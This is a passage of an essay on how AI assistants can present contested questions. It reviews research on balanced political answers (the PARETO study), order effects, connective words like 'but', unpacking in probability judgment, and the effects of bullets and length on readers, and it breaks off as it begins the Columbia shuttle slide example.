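A contested question has no agreed balance of evidence to measure an answer against. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang et al., 2026) measures answers by whether people on opposing sides approve of them. The results, released as a dataset called PARETO, cover 20 American political issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers.

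For each issue, the researchers collected ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly partisan in either direction. Five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama) each answered every question in its default manner. GPT also wrote an answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer with one short paragraph per side. The 7,434 US participants each stated their position on four issues and read one answer on each. They then rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

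They define a neutral answer as one with maximum equal approval. One answer beats another if it gets more approval from one side and at least as much from the other. The answers that no other answer beats make up what economists call the Pareto frontier. The neutral answer is the one on this frontier that minimises |s₁ − s₂|, the gap between the two sides' approval scores.

Both steps are necessary. An answer that argues for one side could be on the frontier, because nothing else pleases that side as much. A refusal to answer could please both sides equally, and very little. The average scores show why a small gap is not enough:

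| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Grok's default answers had as small an average gap as the balanced answers, but both sides liked them less. Of the eight kinds of answer tested, the balanced answers achieved maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other kind did so on more than 15%. The balanced answers also came first on 60% of issues when the gap was measured by ratio or by the lower of the two scores.

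Each side approved of the balanced answer less than an answer that argued its own case, but on average the drop was less than 10%. Approval fell more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on shifting money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people's disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant objected that "There are not two sides of this coin" after reading a balanced answer on school vouchers.

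Complaints of that sort, which the researchers label false balance or both-sidesism, appeared in 10% of the comments from people who strongly disliked a balanced answer and 6% of those from people who strongly disliked a default answer. But fewer people strongly disliked balanced answers (4%, against 7% for default answers), so the complaint came up in about four of every thousand readings of either kind. A more common and more surprising complaint was that the balanced answer was one-sided or unbalanced, a reason given by 45% of the people who strongly disliked one. People with strong views often see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, and giving each side equal paragraphs evidently doesn't prevent the same reaction to AI answers.

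It is hard to say how much of the approval came from symmetry. The researchers asked for default answers of 150 words and capped the balanced ones at 150, so the lengths were similar but not identical. The content differed more, because each balanced answer opened by acknowledging several perspectives and closed with a summary of the trade-offs. Readers may have liked those parts, or just been glad to find their own view included. The researchers did randomise which side came first. They also removed Markdown such as bold type and headings to keep it from affecting the ratings, so the study did not measure the effect of columns or bullets.

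Approval also does not show whether readers took equal paragraphs to mean that the arguments are evenly matched. None of the seven statements was about whether the answer made the two sides look equally strong. Ratings of "This AI response is fair" are not a good substitute, because people rated an answer that argued their own side about as fair as a balanced one.

### Arguments over symmetry

The main argument for symmetry is that it respects the reader's judgment. An assistant that ranked the options in the job example would be replacing the reader's values with its own. Stray and colleagues add older arguments from political philosophy. John Stuart Mill thought that people should meet opposing views "in their most plausible and persuasive form". John Rawls held that fair principles are those people would choose without knowing their own position in society, and someone who didn't know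 which side of a dispute they would be on would be unlikely to choose a rule that favoured one side. For practical reasons, Stray and colleagues would also rather have one source of information that both sides trust than a separate source for each.

However, equal columns are not always the best way to respect the reader's judgment. In the job example, moving costs one month's pay, while the higher salary continues for years. An assistant that gives each of these one line in a column has not really left the weighing to the reader, because the layout gives them equal weight. Adding a sentence to point out that the cost is temporary and the benefit is lasting would help the reader decide while leaving the choice just as open.

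The argument fails altogether on settled questions. Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child cannot judge well if the answer doesn't show which choice the evidence supports. *A dangerous balancing act*, an essay on science reporting, quotes Boyce Rensberger's view that balance in science coverage "means apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". Some news organisations have similar editorial rules.

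Other critics object to symmetry even on questions of value. They argue that treating two sides equally when one has much more power helps preserve the status quo. Stray and colleagues take this objection seriously but offer three replies. Equal treatment gives a minority more than its proportional share. Favouring one side, even the weaker one, would make it harder to keep everyone using the same source of information. And people often disagree about which side has more power.

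Somebody also has to decide which positions to include. Two columns leave no room for a third position, and an answer that included every position would be unreadably long. Stray and colleagues suggest including a position when enough people hold it, whether or not it is plausible in the abstract. That seems reasonable for disputes about values, the only kind they tested, but in disputes about facts it could give a popular falsehood its own column. They expect that seeking equal approval would tend to keep falsehoods out, because people object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they have not tested this. The vaccine experiment gives some reason for doubt, because many of Dixon and Clarke's readers had no side to defend, and the misleading claims left them less certain of the truth.

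## Which side comes first and which comes last

An answer that gives two sides equal space must still put one of them first. Order could matter because early points change how a reader understands later ones, because the last points are easier to remember, or because readers assume the most important point comes first. Psychologists call an advantage for early items a primacy effect and an advantage for late items a recency effect.

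### How early points affect later ones

In one of the classic experiments on order and first impressions, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1946, *Forming Impressions of Personality*) read 34 people a description of somebody as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another 24 people heard the same words in reverse order. The first group mostly imagined an able person with some faults, while the second mostly imagined someone whose problems got in the way of their abilities.

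Asch thought that people formed a general idea of the person from the first words, then interpreted the later words to fit it. People tended to see "impulsive" and "critical" as good qualities when the list began with "intelligent", and as bad ones when it began with "envious". When another 24 people heard the list in both orders, 14 said that their impression had changed. Some of the other ten said they had waited for the whole list before forming an impression.

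These groups were small, and larger modern experiments have found effects of different sizes. *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (Sullivan, 2019) compared descriptions like "fun, witty, and vicious" with the same words reversed. Across five experiments with 2,882 people, putting the most positive word first improved impressions only slightly. *Matters Order* (2019) reports a strong primacy effect among nearly 900 people, but on tests designed to capture automatic reactions.

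Order can also affect how people judge evidence and arguments. Dennis and Ahn, in *Primacy in causal strength judgments*, found that people thought a cause was stronger if they saw the evidence for it before the evidence against it. The Bonn Institute, a German journalism organisation, recounts a 1925 study by Lund in which arguments were more persuasive when they came first.

In the job example, an answer could open with the higher pay, the promotion and the friend. A reader might then imagine life in the new city and think of the parents as people to visit at Christmas. If the answer opened with the parents and the secure job, the same reader might imagine a settled life and think of the friend as the one to visit.

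In another experiment, Asch told 52 people that "intelligent, industrious, impulsive" described one person and "critical, stubborn, envious" another, then revealed that both lists described the same person. Of these people, 32 had trouble combining the words into one impression, mostly because the two sets seemed contradictory. Only 9 of 24 people who had heard all six words together reported any difficulty. Sorting reasons under two headings might similarly make the sides of a decision seem more opposed than a mixed paragraph would, although readers of an answer know from the start that all the reasons concern one decision.

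### Search results

The largest reported order effects come from studies of search engines. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson described five experiments in the United States and India and concluded that biased search rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* advises caution about applying the Indian results to a whole electorate, because not every voter looks up candidates on a search engine and the researchers assumed the effect would be equally strong for every undecided voter.

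Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, repeated the experiment with other topics. They recruited 1,137 Americans with no strong views on their assigned topic, which was artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. Participants had up to 15 minutes to explore 30 web pages through an imitation of Google that showed six results per screen. A third of the participants saw results ordered from most in favour of one view to most against it, another third saw the reverse order, and the rest saw results that alternated between the two sides.

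The number of people choosing the view favoured by the ranking rose by 25.0% for AI, 30.9% for fracking and 17.8% for sexuality. These percentages are relative to the starting numbers, which makes the change sound larger than it was. In the AI experiment, the number rose from 124 to 155 of the 246 people who saw a biased ranking, or from 50% to 63%.

Everyone had access to the same 30 pages, but order may not be the only explanation, because few people read 30 pages. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes a similar experiment in which people who used ordinary search results opened about four on average. If they started at the top of a biased ranking, they would have read mostly one side.

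In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate the effect of order from the effect of what people read. They showed 364 people with mild opinions a single page of ten search results, five on each side of a debated topic such as whether obesity is a disease. In the most lopsided version, all five results for one side came first, while other versions mixed the two sides more evenly.

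People's opinions moved by about one point on a seven-point scale, with no significant difference between versions. The researchers calculated that the data were about 8.6 times more likely if order made no difference than if it did. But they had designed the experiment to detect a moderate effect, so it could have missed a small one.

In the most lopsided version, supporting pages made up 74% of the pages people opened when those results came first, and 32% when they came last. The first group became more supportive by 0.50 points on average, and the second less supportive by 0.17. Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers of pages from each side, the side the ranking favoured had no detectable effect on opinions. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, but the results suggest that the ranking affected opinions mainly by affecting what people read.

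That makes the search experiments a poor guide to short answers. Someone who asks about the job and gets six sentences will probably read all six. An answer several screens long is more like a page of search results, because a reader may stop before reaching the side that comes last.

### Ballots

A ballot lists only names, usually with a party or an occupation, so voters can easily read all of it. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, studied 118 races in three Ohio counties in 1992. Officials had rotated the names between precincts so that each candidate came first in some of them. Order had a reliable effect in 48% of the races, nearly always helping the candidate listed first, by an average of 2.5%.

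California draws letters from a lottery container to decide the order of names, then rotates the names through its 80 assembly districts. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used these lotteries to study 473 candidates between 1978 and 2002. They estimated how many percentage points a candidate gained by coming first instead of anywhere else:

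| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republican | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

The general-election figures for the two main parties have a margin of error of about one point, so they are consistent with no effect. In primaries, where all candidates on a ballot belong to the same party, the order of names may have changed the winner in as many as 12% of races.

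Earlier researchers had reported much larger effects, including an estimate that George W. Bush gained about nine points in California in 2000 from being listed first on the ballot instead of last. Ho and Imai point out that the state holds only one lottery per election, and that Bush's name happened to come first in districts with more registered Republicans. When they compared first position with all other positions, not just last, the gain shrank to about one point.

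The two studies disagree about how much order helps well-known candidates, but both found stronger effects where voters had less information. Ho and Imai suggest that reading about each extra candidate takes effort, so some voters choose before they reach the end of the list. Miller and Krosnick add that people tend to look for reasons to vote for a candidate, and look less thoroughly as they tire further down the list. Neither explanation requires voters to think anyone has recommended the first name.

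### Reading a list as a ranking

Readers might instead assume that the writer put the most important item first. Sullivan tested this by telling some people that a person had compiled the list of adjectives and others that a computer had ordered it randomly, but found no evidence that this inference caused the primacy effect. Leong's basketball study had a similar result for wording, and the same caveat about automatic inferences applies here.

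Search engines rank their results, so people have good reason to treat the order as a ranking. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* suggests that people learn from everyday searches to trust the top result. Someone who looks up the capital of Kentucky finds the right answer at the top, and may then trust the top result similarly when searching for the best brand of guitar. People could bring this habit to an assistant's lists, even though the assistant may have listed its points in no particular order.

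Numbering a list makes readers more likely to think of a ranking, because people associate "1" with first place. The HTML standard reserves numbered lists for items whose order affects the meaning, and bulleted lists for the rest. But numbers have uses other than ranking, such as showing the steps of a recipe or letting a reader ask about "point 4". On the punch-card ballots in two of the Ohio counties, voters used the number beside each name to find the square to punch.

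An assistant could number the considerations in the job example like this:

1. A close friend lives in the new city.
2. The new job pays more.
3. The new job offers a better chance of promotion.
4. Your present job is secure.
5. Your parents live near your present home.
6. Moving would cost about a month's pay.

A reader could take the numbering to mean that the friend matters most and the cost of moving least. Bullets would still put the friend first, but they wouldn't explicitly rank the reasons. The numbering also places every reason to stay below every reason to move. Restarting at 1 for the reasons to stay would avoid that, although the friend and the secure job would then each look like the best reason on their side.

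The wording around a list can show whether its items are ranked, as "in order of importance" and "in no particular order" do. Without such a phrase, it is unclear whether a numbered list of reasons is ranked. Numbered instructions are less ambiguous because readers naturally take them as a sequence.

### When the last item has the advantage

People who read a list of options usually favour the early ones. Miller and Krosnick report that dozens of experiments with visual lists nearly always found this bias, including in multiple-choice tests. When people hear the options read aloud, they overwhelmingly tend to pick the last one. An assistant's answer might therefore sway people towards the first side when they read it and towards the last side when they hear it.

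Miller and Krosnick also expect people who dislike every option to favor the last one (a recency effect), because a tired reader would think of more objections to the first option than to the last. This is a prediction from their theory, and in the Ohio races the first name nearly always had the advantage.

People remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Murray Glanzer and Anita Cunitz, people who recalled a list of words immediately did especially well on the last few. When they had to count for 30 seconds before recalling the words, they lost that advantage but still remembered the first few words better than those in the middle. Carney and Banaji, in *First is Best*, also describe better memory for what comes first as a well-established finding in people and animals.

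Timing also affects whether the first or second argument has the advantage. In 1959, Norman Miller and Donald Campbell gave people the two sides of a court case and varied the timing. When people heard both sides together and judged the case a week later, the first side had the advantage. When people heard the sides a week apart and judged right after the second, the second side had the advantage. An assistant normally gives both sides within seconds, which is similar to the condition that favored the first side, but many readers will decide within minutes instead of a week later.

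If an answer about the job starts with the higher pay and ends with the parents, a reader who replies to the employer straight away may remember the parents most clearly, while someone who thinks about it over the weekend may be more likely to remember the pay.

Longer acquaintance can also reduce the influence of early information. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) reports that when people judged others from their actual behaviour in a series of situations, their overall impressions were more closely related to the later situations than to the earlier ones.

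### "But" and the closing sentence

Within a sentence, the connecting word can matter more than the order. "The pay is better, but you would leave your friends" leans towards staying, and swapping the two halves makes it lean towards going.

The French linguists Jean-Claude Anscombre and Oswald Ducrot explained the difference in the 1970s and 1980s. They argued that speakers use words such as "but" to guide listeners toward a conclusion as well as to convey facts. In "P but Q", the speaker presents P as a reason for some conclusion and Q as a stronger reason against it, so the whole sentence supports the same conclusion as Q. The speaker doesn't have to state that conclusion, because the listener can work it out.

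One way to check this is to continue the sentence. "The pay is better, but you would leave your friends, so you should probably stay" sounds natural. Ending it with "so you should probably go" sounds like a mistake, even though someone could easily believe that the pay matters more. (Anscombre and Ducrot set aside the "but" in phrases like "not Monday but Tuesday", which corrects a statement instead of weighing reasons. German has a separate word for it, "sondern".)

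This differs from a recency effect because the side that comes last is not always favored. "The pay is better, although you would leave your friends" ends with the reason to stay but still favors going. "Although" usually marks the weaker reason, whether its clause comes first or last. Replacing "but" with "and" removes most of the lean, though some readers may still infer a "but" between two facts that point in opposite directions.

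"However" can give a whole paragraph more weight than the one before it. An answer might give three reasons to move, then start a new paragraph with "However" and give three reasons to stay. The word presents the reasons to stay as the ones that count. A reader who infers that the assistant favours staying has understood the word correctly, even if the model produced it only as a routine link between paragraphs.

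The closing sentence can also make a balanced list favor one side. Suppose the six considerations appear in equal columns, and the answer ends with "Your parents do live near your present home." The list already includes this fact, but readers may naturally take it as the deciding factor because the answer repeats it where they expect a conclusion.

An ending such as "It depends on what matters most to you" leaves the decision open. "You would earn more but see less of your parents" leans towards staying because of the word "but", even though it sounds like a neutral summary. The balanced political answers that Stray and colleagues tested ended with a summary of the trade-offs. The researchers did not compare them with the same answers without the summary, so we don't know how much a last sentence affects readers of such answers.

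### How much order is likely to matter in a short answer

Many of these effects are small, and most of the evidence comes from situations where people knew little or didn't much care. The Ohio ballot effects were stronger in counties where voters knew less about politics, and Epstein and Li excluded people with strong opinions. Asch's participants knew nothing about the person except six words. Someone deciding whether to move away from their parents already knows how they feel about them, and listing the parents first instead of fourth probably won't change that. Order could matter more if the same person asked about two pension plans they had never heard of.

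Order could matter more in short answers than on ballots or search pages. California assigns ballot positions by lottery, so a candidate's position doesn't reflect merit. An assistant's answer comes from a single source that people have asked for advice, so they have more reason to wonder why one side came first. Even a small effect could add up if an assistant opened with the same side in millions of answers.

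## How much space and how many points each side gets

An assistant can also favour a side by making more points for it or by spending more words on each point. The two need not go together. Five short bullets can take up less of the screen than one long paragraph, and it isn't obvious which looks like the stronger case. (Audits of assistants' answers combine them in a measure of words per argument.)

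### When the number of points persuades

In 1984 the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested whether people are persuaded by the number of arguments or by their quality. Students read either three or nine arguments for requiring undergraduates to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating, and the arguments were either all strong or all weak. The researchers told some students that the exam could be introduced at their university the next year, and others that it was a decade away.

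Students who would never have to take the exam agreed more after nine arguments than after three, even when the arguments were weak. Those who might have to take it paid more attention to the quality of the arguments. Adding strong arguments made them agree more, but adding weak ones did not.

In *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) cite the result to support the idea that some readers follow a rule of thumb that makes long messages more persuasive than short ones. Following the rule takes little effort, whereas telling a good argument from a bad one takes careful reading, which people do only if they are both motivated and able to. *Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’ Arguments* (2002) illustrates motivation by contrasting buying a house with buying detergent.

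Moving to another city for a job is more like buying a house, so someone deciding whether to move would probably notice that having a friend there matters less than a promotion. The same person comparing two unfamiliar pension plans might be just as motivated but unable to judge the arguments, and might go by how many each plan has in its favor.

It is also unclear what made the strong arguments strong. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken write in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* that Petty and Cacioppo did not separate how desirable an outcome is from how probable it is. "A better chance of promotion" could persuade because promotion is attractive, even if the chance is only slightly better.

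### Weak points among strong ones

Petty and Cacioppo's nine arguments were all of similar quality, but most lists mix strong points with weak ones. If readers judge a list by the average quality of its points, a weak point makes the whole case look weaker.

Government agencies and a non-profit seem to have made this mistake with "top 10" lists of reasons to quit smoking, vote or get fit. Weaver, Hock and Garcia, in *“Top 10” reasons*, found that including mildly strong reasons made such lists less persuasive than shorter lists of only the strong ones. An earlier set of seven studies, *The Presenter's Paradox*, suggests why people write such lists anyway. Presenters include all the favourable information they have because they expect it to add up, but their audience averages it. In one study, presenters spent extra money to make a bundle of products look more expensive, but this made it look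 cheaper.

Comparison seems to change this. Weaver and Garcia, in *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, give the example of a CV that lists jobs at Goldman Sachs and the Railway Credit Union. They found that people average the items when they judge such a package by itself, but add them when they see it next to another. So the friend might weaken a list that contains only reasons to move, yet strengthen the same list when reasons to stay appear beside it. That is a guess, because a CV is compared with other CVs, not with reasons against hiring anyone. Someone might also judge the reasons to move before reaching the other column.

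Dilution affects warnings too. In *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) played 804 Americans a real commercial for the antidepressant Cymbalta. Half heard the full 78 seconds, and the other half heard a version three seconds shorter that left out three minor side effects. People who heard the full commercial rated the side effects as less severe overall, even though the serious ones were the same in both versions. They also remembered more of the serious side effects than the other group did (3.18 on average, against 2.78), so they had not simply stopped listening.

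The effect also appeared in print advertisements for other drugs. It averaged 0.285 standard deviations across the experiments, which is fairly small. In several, people did not find the drug significantly more attractive as a result. Dilution disappeared when the researchers set the serious side effects in larger, bold red type. The minor side effects worked the same way whether they came before or after the serious ones.

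In all of these experiments, the longer lists contained extra claims, so the results are evidence about how many points to include, and only indirectly about how to divide up the same material.

### Describing a possibility in more detail

A writer can also give a side more space by describing one of its points in more detail. The main theory of what this does to people's estimates of probability comes from Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, who published *Support Theory* (1994) long before Koehler's experiments on false balance. They proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. In their formula, the judged probability that A is true rather than B is:

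P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. Two descriptions of the same event can have different support. In 1997 Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky revised the theory to say that, if A₁ and A₂ are separate possibilities that together make up A:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Replacing a general description with its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, can therefore increase support but never reduce it. Judging each part separately can increase the total further.

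Suppose someone is wondering whether they would regret moving. Regret has a support of 2 and no regret has a support of 3, so the judged probability of regret is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. An answer then describes regret as "missing your parents, disliking the work, or being sorry for some other reason", and its support rises to 3. The probability becomes 3 / (3 + 3) = 0.5, although the list covers nothing that "regret" didn't. If the answer had instead unpacked the ways of being glad, and raised the support for no regret from 3 to 4.5, the probability of regret would have fallen to 2 / 6.5, or about 0.31. (All these numbers are invented.)

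Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested unpacking on doctors. They described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 doctors at Stanford. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half got the same list with three more diagnoses named, which the first group should have counted under "none of the above". "None of the above" got 50% in the short list, but the same possibilities got a total of 69% in the long one. The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one. The tendency to split probability evenly across categories could explain much of this, since an even split would give gastroenteritis a third of the total in the short list and a sixth in the long one.

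Another of their experiments more closely resembles reading an assistant's answer. They told 148 medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache, and said that many diagnoses were possible. One version named only sinusitis as an example, and the other named sinusitis and four more serious conditions. 20% of students who read the short version chose a brain scan, compared with 32% of those who read the long one.

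The students may have inferred that whoever wrote the longer sentence took the serious conditions seriously, which would be a case of information leakage. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that such inferences may contribute to unpacking effects, but doubt that they explain everything. When one group of students estimated a heart patient's chance of surviving a hospital stay and another group estimated the chance of dying, the averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If being asked about an outcome made it seem likelier, the total should have exceeded 100%. When four groups of doctors each judged one of four possible outcomes, the total was 164%.

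*Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (Fox and Birke, 2002) reports six studies with attorneys, which found that unpacking also affected their forecasts and their advice on settlements. Attorneys were more likely to advise rejecting a settlement when they saw more detail about how the client could win, and accepting one when they saw more detail about how the client could lose.

Changing people's estimates doesn't always change their choices, though. In *From Confidence to Spillover Effects* (2026), unpacking made people give higher estimates of carbon dioxide emissions from travel, but it affected whether they switched from flying to the train only indirectly, through their intentions. A further study reproduced the results only when it expressed emissions as percentages, not in tonnes.

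### When detail lowers the estimate

Unpacking does not always raise probability estimates. Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted that it would in three problems and found the effect in two. People thought "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" was a more likely cause of death than "homicide", and "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" was more likely than a trial not ending in a guilty verdict. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) describe these results in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* and report an experiment in which unpacking lowered estimates.

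One of their scenarios was about Sarah, a happy eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some participants judged how likely it was that she hated some types of pets. Others judged how likely it was that she hated "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three questions cover the same animals, and each stated that the alternative was loving all pets. Averaged over all the scenarios, the estimates were:

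| How the question described the possibility | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| In general terms | 56.2% |
| With a typical example, such as tarantulas | 57.3% |
| With an untypical example, such as horses | 44.6% |

According to support theory, the last figure can't be lower than the first. The researchers think people reading a general description already have typical examples in mind, so naming one changes nothing. Naming an unlikely example, they think, makes people include something they had rightly ignored. When participants memorised a list of words that included "horses" and then answered the general question, their estimates hardly changed, so merely thinking of the example was not enough to produce the effect.

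Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that typical examples had no effect on estimates and that atypical ones lowered them. This result carries some extra weight because it contradicts a theory that Rottenstreich had helped to develop.

Estimates also depend on how varied the examples are. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai asked people how likely it was that an Italian businessman would travel to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". People gave lower estimates for questions like this than for versions with more varied examples, such as Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. The researchers had expected varied examples to raise estimates by bringing more of the category to mind, but a test did not support that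 explanation.

The results may conflict because people sometimes add and sometimes average here as well. According to the 2001 paper, they may add when thinking about frequencies or reasons, and average when judging how well each example fits a description. If so, unpacking one side's reasons in an assistant's answer should usually help that side, but nobody seems to have tested this with an actual answer.

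### Splitting and stretching the job example

Suppose the higher pay consists of a bigger salary, a larger bonus and a larger pension contribution, and that the answer originally put all of this in one bullet. It could split that bullet into three and, on the other side, expand the point about the parents:

**Reasons to move**

- The new job pays a higher salary.
- The new job pays a larger bonus.
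- The new job pays more into your pension.
- The new job offers a better chance of promotion.
- A close friend lives in the new city.

**Reasons to stay**

- Your parents live near your present home. You can have lunch with them on Sundays, help when either is ill, and still sleep in your own bed.
- Your present job is secure.
- Moving would cost about a month's pay.

Splitting the pay adds no claims, so it is purely a change of form. Its effect depends on how the reader judges the list. Say that the reader would give the pay a strength of 9, the promotion 6 and the friend 3, and would divide the 9 into 6 for salary, 2 for the bonus and 1 for the pension:

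| How the reader judges the case for moving | Pay in one bullet | Pay in three bullets |
|---|---|---|
| By counting points | 3 | 5 |
| By adding their strengths | 18 | 18 |
| By averaging their strengths | 6 | 3.6 |
| By adding, but giving the three parts of the pay 12 in total | 18 | 21 |

The bottom row is loosely based on the idea from support theory that parts can seem to add up to more than the whole. The theory is about how likely something is, while these numbers rate how good it is. Still, the same split could make moving look better, worse or no different.

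Expanding the point about the parents adds content, since the original didn't mention lunch or illness. Support theory suggests these details would make regret seem more likely. But a reader who sees their parents every Sunday has already thought of lunch, so mentioning it may have no effect. A more trivial detail, such as being able to water the parents' tomatoes in August, could even weaken the point.

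### Why equal word counts can still be unfair

Each side of that answer has 39 words, but one side has five points and the other three, and more than two thirds of the words for staying are about the parents. The answer would satisfy a rule requiring equal length, and so would a version in which half of the words for moving were about the bonus.

Equal length also fails when much of the text given to a side weakens that side's case. "The new job pays more, although rents are higher there, the bonus depends on the company's results and the first three months are a trial period" adds length to the column for moving, but most of it gives reasons for caution. A point with a long caveat can be weaker than the same point stated in five words. The caveat can also lose force if readers overlook the serious warning about the trial period among the minor ones.

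Sivanathan and Kakkar trace the lists of side effects in American drug advertisements to a rule of this kind. The Food and Drug Administration asks for a fair balance between benefits and risks, including enough space or airtime for the risks. Sivanathan and Kakkar's results suggest that advertisers can comply by listing minor side effects along with serious ones, which makes the drug seem safer. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors compare possibilities at similar levels of detail, which seems a better standard than equal length. Under that standard, an assistant's answer would not set "the new job pays more" against a whole paragraph about Sunday lunch.

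Even at the same level of detail, some points take longer to explain than others. A point's importance is how much it should affect the decision, and its explanatory need is how many words this particular reader requires to understand it. The two can differ widely:

| Point | Importance | Explanatory need |
|---|---|---|
| Your parents live nearby. | Possibly decisive | Almost none, as the reader knows them |
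| The new job pays more. | High | Low |
| Leaving before April forfeits part of this year's bonus. | Low | A few sentences on how the bonus works |
| The new contract restricts which employers you can join afterwards. | Depends on the terms | A paragraph |

If an assistant wrote as much as it took to explain each point, the parents would get one line and the bonus three or four. A reader who took length as a sign of importance would then get the ranking backwards. Readers can make the same mistake with unfamiliar options. An answer comparing a train with a new kind of shared taxi has to explain the taxi, but the extra sentences don't mean the assistant prefers it.

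One option may also get more space than another because it needs safety warnings. If someone with a sore back asks whether to try exercises or painkillers, the answer may need several sentences about the painkillers' doses, the risk of stomach bleeding, and interactions with other medicines. These warnings belong in the answer even if the dangers are rare, because missing one could lead to serious harm. A reader might take the longer section on painkillers as a recommendation, a sign of danger, or neither.

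Length is therefore better evidence of what an assistant treats as important when the points are equally familiar and easy to explain. Even then, it may reflect only a general habit of writing long answers, since people who rate answers tend to prefer longer ones.

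## Bullets, headings, bold text and tables

Bullets, headings, bold text and tables help people find, compare and remember information. They can also suggest that two points matter equally or that a drawback is a danger.

### Bullets and the words they leave out

As well as giving its items the same rank, a bulleted list usually drops the words that would relate one item to another, such as "because", "unless" and "outweighs". An answer about the job might include these two bullets:

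- The new job pays more.
- Moving would cost about a month's pay.

A writer who puts both facts in one sentence has to decide how they relate. "The new job pays more, which would soon cover the month's pay that moving costs" favours moving, while "The new job pays more, but moving would cost about a month's pay" favours staying. The bullets have the advantage of favouring neither, but a reader may then take them as two separate reasons that cancel each other out.

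Bullets can also make one reason look like two. A list of reasons to take a new job might give one bullet to the company's growth and another to the better chance of promotion, even if the growth matters to the reader only because it improves that chance. Few people would count the reason twice if a sentence joined the two facts with "because".

In *Strategic Stories* (1998), Shaw, Brown and Bromiley make a similar complaint about business plans. Shaw oversaw planning at the manufacturer 3M and had critiqued hundreds of plans, most of them written in bullets. The three argue that a list can show only its items' order in time, their relative priority or their membership in the same set, and only one of these at a time.

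One of their examples is a five-year plan with three objectives: raise market share by 25%, raise profits by 30%, and introduce ten new products a year. The planners may have thought that a bigger market share would raise profits, which would then pay for new products, or that new products would raise both market share and profits. Or they may have expected a windfall to pay for advertising and product development, which would raise market share. The list is consistent with all three strategies, even though they are quite different.

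Shaw and his co-authors concede that this vagueness can be politically useful, because people who disagree can all accept the same list. A list of considerations on a contested question might likewise please both sides, because each reader can supply the missing connections.

Their evidence is experience, though, and their main demonstration isn't a fair test. They compare two versions of a plan for a division that makes vehicle graphics, one in three bullets and the other a narrative. The narrative is many paragraphs long and adds competitors, costs, technologies and dates. It is clearer, but almost any format would be clearer with that much more information.

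Bullets do better in experiments that compare lists with running text. In *Using Lists to Improve Text Access*, Seki found that people recalled the items of a list better when each had its own line than when they ran on continuously. The separate lines also let readers go back to particular points. Five experiments with health flyers, direct-mail letters and recipes compared bullets with the same items in a paragraph. Bullets improved memory for the items in three, although less so when the items were of different kinds. In two, people remembered less of the text around the list. Two also found that readers had a higher opinion of a text with bullets.

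Forgetting the text around a list could matter for an assistant's answer, because the sentence that weighs the points against each other usually comes just before or after the list. A reader could remember all six considerations about the job and forget the remark that the moving cost is small compared with several years of higher pay. But these experiments measured memory and liking, and did not test the main criticism of bullets, which is that readers of a list understand less about how its items relate.

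### Nested bullets and the Columbia slide

Indenting some bullets under others ranks the points, and the ranking can be wrong. The information designer Edward Tufte made a case study of this. In January 2003, debris struck the left wing of the space shuttle Columbia 81 seconds after launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, Boeing engineers assessed the damage for NASA in three sets of PowerPoint slides.

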